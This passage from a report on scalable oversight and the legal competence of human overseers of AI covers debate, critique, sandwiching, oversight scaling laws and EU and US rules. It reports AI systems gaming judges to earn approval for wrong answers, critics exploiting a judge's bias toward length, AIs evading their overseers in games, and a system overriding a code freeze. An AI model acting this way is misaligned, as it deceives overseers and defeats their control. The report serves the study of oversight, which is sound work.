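In *critique*, the second AI searches the script for faults, and the manager checks the ones it reports. It might report that the script skips customers who have no email address. The manager could not have found this in the code, but can confirm it by counting those customers in both databases.

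A critic can also miss faults or invent them. In experiments reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an AI critic helped an AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. AI critics can work quickly. One AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in less than a day, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In a survey, authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, among other criteria. But most of these people knew the field, so the survey is weak evidence about whether such reviews would help a non-expert.

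In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. For the script, it might go like this:

1. The first AI argues that the script copies every customer before deleting anything.
2. The second replies that the script merges customers who share an email address.
3. The first answers that those are duplicate entries, so merging them loses nothing.
4. The second names a mother and son who share an address but have separate orders.

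The debate lets the manager look up those two customers instead of evaluating a long piece of code.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. It relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In the full version, developers train the AIs on the judge's decisions, so that a model gains nothing from false claims its opponent can expose.

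Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried a short form of this training on mathematics problems. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker AI acted as judge. Without the critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. Adding the critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best score from 72.6 to 74.7 percent.

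The critics also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials they wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a complicated fault. The experiment used no human judges, so it doesn't show whether they would have the same weakness.

AI could also help overseers who understand the work but have no time to check it all, like Sumner with Bun. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this is a more central use of scalable oversight than judging actions nobody could understand. The evidence for the more elaborate methods still comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

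### Training a strong model on weak labels

In *weak-to-strong training*, the manager would label, say, 1,000 old scripts as safe or unsafe, making some mistakes. Developers would then train a stronger model on these labels and let it judge new scripts. This method doesn't help the overseer with any particular question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, say this research aims to find out whether a strong model can outperform the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data.

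It might, because the strong model may already have learned a good deal about what makes scripts lose data. It would then need the labels mainly to learn which question people want it to answer. If the manager mislabels 20 percent of the scripts at random, the mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn, so it may still learn to classify scripts correctly. But if the manager mislabels 20 percent because they assume that short scripts are always safe, the model can learn that assumption too.

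The manager could not easily tell a model that judged every script correctly from one that had copied the manager's mistakes. The first would disagree with 20 percent of the manager's labels and the second would agree with all of them, so the worse model would look better unless someone who can read code scored both.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed a way to test such methods, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than the non-experts in the experiment but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the AI and the oversight method to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from the experts. When the non-experts are satisfied with the result, the experts score it. The researchers then improve the method and try again.

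In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Clinicians then judge the advice. The hope is to find methods reliable enough to use on tasks where no expert is available to judge the results.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people chatted with an AI model and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each.

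| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, at its best setting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone. However, each group had only four people, after the researchers excluded one from each for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not.

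Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. Some of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answers to the rest, which is a less encouraging explanation for the results.

A made-up example shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 percent of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55 percent. If the AI gets 66 percent right on every kind of question, and the person takes its answer whenever they don't know their own, together they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.66, or about 80 percent. That is about 14 points better than the AI alone, even though the person caught none of its errors on the questions they couldn't answer. If the AI improves to 95 percent,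 the combination gets 97 percent, so the person adds only 2 points, and an overseer who knew none of the answers would add nothing.

### What debate has done for human judges

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a text write one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect one. Judges who had not read the whole text were no better at choosing between the answers after reading the arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

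Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates. Their debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who could read a science fiction story that the judge could not. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for a randomly assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

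*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, but with AI debaters. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Without help, people chose the right answer 60 percent of the time.

In both experiments, the judges lacked a text rather than a skill, so they could understand the right passage once a debater showed it to them. A manager who can't program may not understand a line of code even when it is quoted accurately. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to testing a gap in knowledge. They asked non-experts to choose between two statements about scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no hidden text and relied only on the existing knowledge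 of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5.

| Experiment | Correct with one adviser | Correct with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human debaters (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| Hidden stories, AI debaters (2024) | 78% | 88% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology, AI debaters (2026) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat a single adviser by about 10 points each time, but it did not make the judges in the 2026 experiment reliable. Their accuracy rose from 41 percent to 58 percent, on questions where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They started so low partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, and debate corrected some of these beliefs.

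The skill of the debaters also matters. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate was no better than a single adviser. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive reduced it. This is perhaps the best argument for debate, since persuasive skill seems to help the judge when each adviser has an opponent.

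It is easy to do better than a single adviser who is deliberately wrong half the time. In practice, an overseer usually has an AI that is right most of the time, and could accept all its answers. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than that, which is harder. The 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI was usually right. They got 55 percent correct before questioning the AI and 71 percent afterward, but the AI alone got 75 percent.

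Of the 192 cases in which the AI's initial answer was wrong, participants got 72 right. The overall scores imply that they also rejected about 100 of the 576 correct answers. Reading arguments for both sides first made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall score. In a second study, participants who did online research became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

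An organisation could make better use of its judges by combining their votes. When Carro and colleagues grouped their participants and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. Having the judges discuss the debate brought no further gain. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judges were right 61 percent of the time after the debate, but 75 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28 percent of their answers reached that level, so an organisation that sent the rest to an expert would still need the expert for most questions.

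AI models can also act as judges, and sometimes do better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 assessed 70.1 percent of claims correctly with debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs got 78.5 percent. But Carro and colleagues found that debate improved some AI judges and made others worse, so an overseer who uses an AI judge may just face the same problem in overseeing the judge.

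### When the AI is much stronger than its overseer

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance of catching a misbehaving AI changes as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. It treats oversight as a game in which one AI model, the *Guard*, tries to catch misbehaviour and another, the *Houdini*, tries to get away with it.

The players have Elo ratings, the measure of skill that chess players use. The weaker player's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two ratings:

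chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9 percent of games. But a gap in general ability need not produce the same gap in a particular game. In Engels and colleagues' model, a player's rating at a game stays flat while the player is too weak to play properly, rises with general ability, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps. At noughts and crosses, for example, a chess grandmaster has no advantage over any careful adult.

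Engels and colleagues also consider a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Each step is easier than one large jump, but they all have to succeed. Five steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time succeed together only 59 percent of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gives the best chance of success across a total gap of 400 points in general ability:

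| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge that a claim is false | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden traitor through conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent dangerous military escalation | 9.4% |

Oversight therefore succeeds only about half the time in the most favourable game, and less often against stronger systems. The manager's problem is most like Backdoor Code, where oversight fails nine times in ten. These figures depend on the models and games the researchers chose, and they describe an AI that is trying to evade its overseer. Ordinary mistakes might be easier to catch, because the agent isn't hiding them.

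### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate works only if the side that is right can show the judge where the other side's argument fails. Suppose the AI defending the migration script gives a 100-step argument that no record can be lost. Its opponent has good reason to doubt this, because similar scripts have lost records, but it cannot find the faulty step. The first AI may be unable to find it too. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. If only one step is wrong and the opponent picks a step at random for the manager to check, it will pick the faulty one 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the manager will see a sound step and probably side with the wrong AI.

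In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to keep a long argument from winning just because nobody can locate its flaw. Carro and colleagues list it among the theoretical work on debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each step is to be correct, without finding the faulty one. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99 percent chance, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of being correct, so the manager should not rely on it. If the prover thinks the estimates are wrong, it has to identify a mistaken one, and the two AIs then examine that step in the same way.

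Prover-estimator debate only works under certain assumptions, one of which is that the conclusion of a good argument should not depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The example does not meet this assumption, because raising each step's chance of being correct from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance for the whole argument from 37 to 90 percent. We can hardly expect a manager to tell a 99 percent chance from a 99.9 percent chance. The method may therefore require AIs to find arguments that are shorter or less sensitive to such changes, and these may not exist for every true claim.

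### Questions without an agreed answer

Experts agree on what it means for a script to lose a record, but they may not agree on whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. If that question is split up, a person can check some parts, such as whether the model tried to get round its restrictions during a test. Other parts remain a matter of judgment, such as how well a test in an artificial setting predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

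Combining the answers is also difficult. If ten favourable safety tests all assume that the model cannot recognise a test, an error in that assumption could undermine all ten. Existing forms of decomposition and debate have no good way to combine evidence that shares assumptions like this. Sandwiching is also of limited use, because experts who disagree cannot supply a reliable score.

Supporters of these methods can reply that the parts only have to be easier to judge than the whole. A person may do better making three difficult judgments than a single enormous one. Researchers can also test the methods on questions that were once open but now have known answers, as long as the AI has not seen those answers. Good results would be encouraging but would not prove that the methods work on questions that are still open. For a decision about releasing a model, a debate might do more to show the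 overseer what the disagreement depends on than to settle it.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

An AI assistant is least useful when it misses the same faults as the system it checks. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20 percent of faults, and the manager stops the script if either one raises an alarm. If they miss faults independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, that figure is 20 percent, and the second checker catches nothing the first one missed.

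| How the checkers' misses overlap | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40 |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 100 |
| Identical | 200 |

Each checker catches 80 percent of faults in all three cases, so the manager cannot tell from their individual records which case applies. To find out, somebody has to test both checkers on the same known faults and count how many both miss. Independent checkers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5 percent of sound scripts, together they wrongly flag 9.75 percent if their mistakes are independent and 5 percent if they are identical.

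Carro and colleagues' experiments suggest that mixing models can help AI judges reach correct answers. They had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final answer. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, a change that may have been chance. With judges from several models, it rose from 58 to 64 percent. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. However, the judges in the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the use of different models may not fully explain the improvement.

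Copies of one model can still be useful to each other. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, a single model both wrote and criticised the solutions, and the criticism helped the judge. A model may well find a mistake when asked to look for one, even if it would have made the same mistake while writing. But if the model has never learned that a mother and son can share an email address, giving it a different role won't help.

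The manager's simplest protection is a check that doesn't depend on either AI. Counting the customers before and after a trial run takes no programming skill, and a count that is too low is a reason not to run the script, even if both AIs have approved it. The count won't show whether an order has moved to the wrong customer, so the manager would also need to look up some orders.

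## What competence does the law require of an overseer?

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use *high-risk* AI systems to appoint an overseer. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, score creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain regulated products. The Act calls the company that develops such a system its *provider* and an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, its *deployer*. Article 14 covers what the provider's system must let an overseer do, and Article 26 covers whom the deployer must appoint.

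### What an overseer must be able to do

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The hospital administrator who oversees a scan-reading tool without being able to read scans could do some of them:

| Article 14 | The administrator |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Would notice a crash but not a missed bleed |
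| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Can stay aware, but has no opinion of their own to compare |
| Interpret its output correctly | Can learn what a probability score means |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Has the authority, but cannot tell when to use it |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Can press the button |

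The list does not include taking over the task. An administrator who overrides a report of "no bleed" rejects the report, but somebody else still has to read the scan.

The third item is the most ambiguous. On a narrow reading, the overseer has to know what a score of 0.8 means, while on a broad one they also have to know whether 0.8 is plausible for this patient, which requires a radiologist. Article 14 mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account, which perhaps favours the narrow reading.

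The second item concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or lack of output, over one's own evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Clinicians can at least return to their own diagnosis once they become suspicious.

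Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. These overseers do perform the AI's task, since each must decide whether the match is right. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

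The Act's preamble also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that work without the overseer's judgment and that the system itself cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). Lemkin's freeze on code changes was not such a constraint, because the system could override it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers may organise their own resources, so a hospital could pair the administrator with a radiologist. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 26 does not require the hospital to keep a replacement service ready in case it has to suspend use.

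These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would normally include a tool that reads scans. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them.

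### Nobody has defined competence

Neither article names a qualification, a test or a minimum amount of practice, such as the shifts that American reactor operators must work to stay qualified. California's SB 1246 is more specific and requires remote drivers to have a driving licence.

The 2026 amendments (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had enough "AI literacy". Organisations must now support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The new wording limits only the duty in Article 4, so a hospital could not use it to excuse an incompetent overseer under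 Article 26. But it removes one way a minimum standard might have developed.

A technical standard may eventually help. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. If the standard gains full legal recognition, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

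The standard is still a draft. The German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of public comment. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a document for all sectors, aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Such a standard might explain how to work out what an overseer needs to know, but it is unlikely to specify how well the overseer of a scan-reading tool must read scans. It is also not aimed mainly at deployers, who have the duty to appoint competent people.

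The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address whether a system counts as high-risk, not how competent its overseer must be. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes them as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, as covering only a person who cannot in fact overturn the output. The quoted wording makes no such distinction, so adding even a highly competent reviewer would not take a system out of the high-risk class or avoid the rules for that class.

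In the meantime, companies have to decide for themselves what competence means. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who has authority but gives no evidence of competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. The administrator could pass a checklist that covered only appointment and training.

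### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

In the United States, competent human review can exempt some medical software from device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets several conditions. The most important is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it.

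Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and displays the patient's test results, allergies and the guideline it applied. A doctor who treats infections can follow that reasoning, reject it and choose another drug. The exemption leaves the software unregulated on the assumption that a qualified person is making the decision anyway.

The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its recommendations. Software for patients does not qualify either. The statute also excludes software that analyses medical images, so the scan-reading tool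 is a regulated device regardless of the radiologist's skill.

The FDA had treated software that offered a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the revision, it intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A doctor who sees one option may have less reason to think of others, but must still be able to check the basis for the recommendation.

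The rule sensibly substitutes outside testing for judgment that the overseer cannot supply. If a model finds a pattern in a million patient records that no doctor can follow, the software should fail the condition and face the FDA's own review. But the condition concerns the professionals the software is meant for, and nobody tests the competence of those who use it. A doctor who has let the program choose antibiotics for ten years still counts as a health professional, as does a dermatologist reading its advice about a heart condition.

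### Two criticisms and a reply

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer objections to a flawed algorithm by promising that an official will review each decision, even though the official cannot correct the algorithm's errors.

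Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would be slow, and some overseers who fail Green's test would still catch errors. He does not propose removing them, but he argues that an agency should not treat their presence as a safeguard without evidence.

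In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human nearest a technology to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. After an accident, this overseer takes the blame and the technology's reputation survives. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators got much of the blame, even though their instruments had misled them.

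The four conditions that Faas and Ditz and their colleagues use come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who call them causal power, epistemic access (suitable knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

The administrator can meet the last two as well as any radiologist. They have causal power to the extent that stopping the tool or rejecting a report prevents harm, which depends on whether someone else is available to read the scan. They fall short on epistemic access because they cannot recognise a missed bleed.

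The conditions are useful because an organisation can supply some of what an overseer lacks. For example, a spending limit that anyone can read gives an overseer epistemic access to one kind of fault. But where no tool or colleague can reveal the fault, the conditions imply that oversight will be ineffective. Gaube and colleagues' list of open research questions includes what should happen in that situation and who is qualified to oversee AI.

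### Could a penalty prove that the fallback is real?

Customers, much like regulators, can see that a firm has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer could override the AI when it matters. Bauer proposes that a firm selling AI-assisted work could prove that its overseer is able to do so by promising to pay a penalty if the work fails. A firm with a competent overseer would expect to pay less often, so it could afford to promise a larger penalty.

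The penalty has to exceed the loss because customers cannot always prove a failure. If a failure costs €100,000 and the customer can prove it 85 percent of the time, the penalty must be at least €100,000 / 0.85, or about €118,000. If the customer's checking tool uses the same underlying model as the firm's AI, and this hides a third of the failures the customer could otherwise prove, the chance of proof falls to about 57 percent and the minimum penalty rises to about €176,000.

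Courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty larger than the loss from the breach. Under a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts strike down a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer argues that keeping a human fallback could be such an interest, but that the reasoning is circular. Courts will protect the interest only if penalties distinguish good firms from bad ones, which requires firms to expect that courts will enforce the penalties.

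In Bauer's model of England, expectations therefore settle at one of two levels. If firms expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, their expectation rises to 4 times the loss. If they expect less, it falls to 1 times the loss, and no penalty can prove anything. Such a fall could happen if insurers withdrew cover. If firms could insure only 1.5 times the value of a job for three of the model's time periods, expectations would stay low even after full insurance returned.

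The model rests on three assumptions:

1. Firms write the largest penalty the law might allow. A court enforces it in full if it recognises the interest in a fallback, and otherwise awards only the loss.
2. A court recognises that interest only if a penalty of that kind would really distinguish good firms from bad ones, given what the market expects courts to enforce.
3. Cases differ in how easily a customer can prove a failure, and proof is never certain.

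The second is demanding because judges would have to assess a whole market as well as the contract before them. Bauer acknowledges that he knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, and he chose the numbers to fit legal sources without estimating them from contracts. He also runs a compliance advisory firm, which could benefit from demand for proof of oversight. Another difficulty is that a firm with a very reliable AI might promise a large penalty cheaply without having any competent human.

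### When the overseer could not have known

Suppose the administrator lets through a report that missed a bleed, and the patient dies. The AI Act places its duties on the hospital, and an employee in the administrator's position owes no separate duty under Article 26. The hospital could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for appointing someone unfit. But a doctor who works alone and uses such a tool may be both deployer and overseer.

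Compensation for the family depends mostly on other laws. The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in February 2025, as Bauer recounts. A revised directive on defective products remains, and member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under it, the family would not have to prove that the tool's maker was careless, and a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but does not compensate an applicant who lost out on a job because an overseer could not judge a ranking.

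The family could also sue the hospital, which is generally liable for its employees' negligence and may itself have been negligent in giving the administrator the role. Whether the administrator is personally liable varies by country. Under English law, being unable to do better is not always a defence. The Court of Appeal held in 1971, in *Nettleship v Weston*, that a learner driver owes the same standard of care as a competent one. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1986), it judged a junior doctor by the post he filled rather than his experience. He had put a catheter into the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby, but he was not negligent, because he had asked a senior colleague to check.

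These cases long predate AI, and courts may not treat an overseer as they treat a driver or a doctor. If they do, the administrator's best protection would be to refer doubtful reports to a radiologist. But the missed bleed gives the administrator no reason for doubt, so the administrator would have to argue that no reasonable person in the post could have seen it, or that the hospital should never have created the post. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone without the necessary knowledge is not morally responsible for the result, but a court need not apply the same test.

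One overseer has already faced criminal charges. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone. She could drive and could have braked, so her case does not settle whether an overseer who watches carefully but cannot recognise the fault would be criminally liable.

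Such a person would need evidence of what the system showed them at the time. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a patient's family discovers the missed bleed two years later, the record that could clear the administrator may no longer exist.

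## How can an organisation test whether its human fallback works?

The EU's AI Act requires a competent overseer but sets no test of competence, so organisations have to design their own. A reasonable test has five steps: name the errors that matter, take the AI away, plant known errors, make the automated checker fail, and repeat the test later. Much of this follows a measurement protocol that Gan and Gan propose alongside their model of fading skill, though they stress that the protocol is not a validated checklist.

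Suppose a furniture wholesaler has an AI agent do its accounts. The agent records about 400 invoices, receipts and payments a week, pays suppliers every Friday and prepares the sales tax return. An automated checker gives each entry a risk score. The office manager, who is well organised but has no training in accounting, looks over the entries before the payments go out. An outside accountant sees the books once a quarter. The company and its results below are imaginary.

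### Name the errors

The owner and the accountant begin by listing errors that would hurt the company and guessing which of the five abilities the manager has for each:

| Error | Notice | Judge | Stop | Take over | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by asking for a refund |
| Paying a fraudster who sent new bank details | If the change is visible | Yes, by phoning the supplier | Yes, until Friday | Yes | Perhaps not |
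| Reclaiming tax that the company must pay | No | No | Yes | No | Only with the accountant |

The owner also sets a pass mark before seeing any results. Suppose the manager should catch 90 percent of errors without the checker while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of sound entries. This requires a d′ of about 2.93 (1.282 + 1.645), where d′ measures how well someone tells faulty work from sound.

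### Take the AI away for a week

In a *takeover drill*, the owner switches the agent off on a Monday and asks the manager to do the accounts until Friday. The drill should fall in a week when the tax return is nearly due, since a quiet week would make the manager look more capable than they are. The manager should have only the help that would be available in a real failure. Gan and Gan warn against relying on an impressive demonstration done with every resource available.

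At three minutes each, the 400 entries take 20 hours, which the manager barely has time for. But only the agent's account can send payments in bulk, and the manager loses a day getting access from the bank. The manager cannot prepare the tax return, which is due in four days, and the accountant is busy for the next six. The owner had assumed the accountant was the fallback for tax, but learns from the drill that the accountant would be too late.

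In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the drill tests handover but not error detection. The manager knew from Monday morning that the agent had stopped, whereas a faulty agent might keep running as usual.

### Plant known errors

To test error detection, the accountant writes 50 faulty entries and mixes them into about 1,600 ordinary entries over four weeks. The owner could not do this alone, because writing a convincing tax error takes some knowledge of tax. The accountant keeps a list of the planted errors and removes them before each Friday's payments. The accountant also verifies 200 real entries so the owner can count false alarms. The manager knows that the checker is off during these weeks.

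The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly suggests testing people who review automated decisions with "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information (ICO's *Human review*).

The accountant spreads the errors thinly because people find rare things less often. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's normal breast cancer screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session. An afternoon's test with an error on every other page would therefore probably overstate how many errors the manager catches in normal work.

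The results of the four weeks are:

| | Entries | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted payment errors | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Planted tax errors | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| All planted errors | 50 | 36 (72%) | 28 |
| Verified sound entries | 200 | 16 (8%) | – |

So d′ = z(72%) − z(8%) = 0.583 − (−1.405), or about 1.99, which is well below 2.93. At the permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the manager would catch about 63 percent of errors, not 90 percent.

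A test of this size gives only a rough estimate of d′. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would give a standard error of about 0.25 in their example. The same method gives about 0.23 here, so the manager's true d′ could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 2.4, a range entirely below the pass mark.

The last column records whether the manager named the actual fault, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, calls a "right-reason hit". The manager flagged 12 tax errors but named the fault in only 4. The accountant had invented suppliers for some of the planted invoices, and the manager flagged these because the names were unfamiliar. Real tax errors would be on invoices from familiar suppliers, so the manager would probably catch even fewer of them.

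### What a perfect score would prove

Even if the manager had caught all 50 planted errors, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Someone who misses 6 percent of errors has a 4.5 percent chance (0.94⁵⁰) of catching 50 in a row. If the agent made 200 real errors a year, the manager might miss 12 of them.

With a perfect score on the 25 tax errors alone, the miss rate for such errors could still be as high as 11 percent. Both limits hold only for real errors that are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

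d′ also cannot be calculated from a hit rate of 100 percent, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total, separately for the faulty and the sound entries. The hit rate becomes 50.5/51, or 99 percent, and d′ is about 3.7.

### Fake weapons in airport scanners

Airports have planted errors on a far larger scale. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

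*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software inserted one into 2.9 percent of bags, close to the wholesaler's rate.

Scoring individual screeners reliably took many images. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker screeners (a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that chance played no part in the differences between scores). In the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners were catching nearly all the fakes and their scores differed little. They may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the images. For decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at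 least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images.

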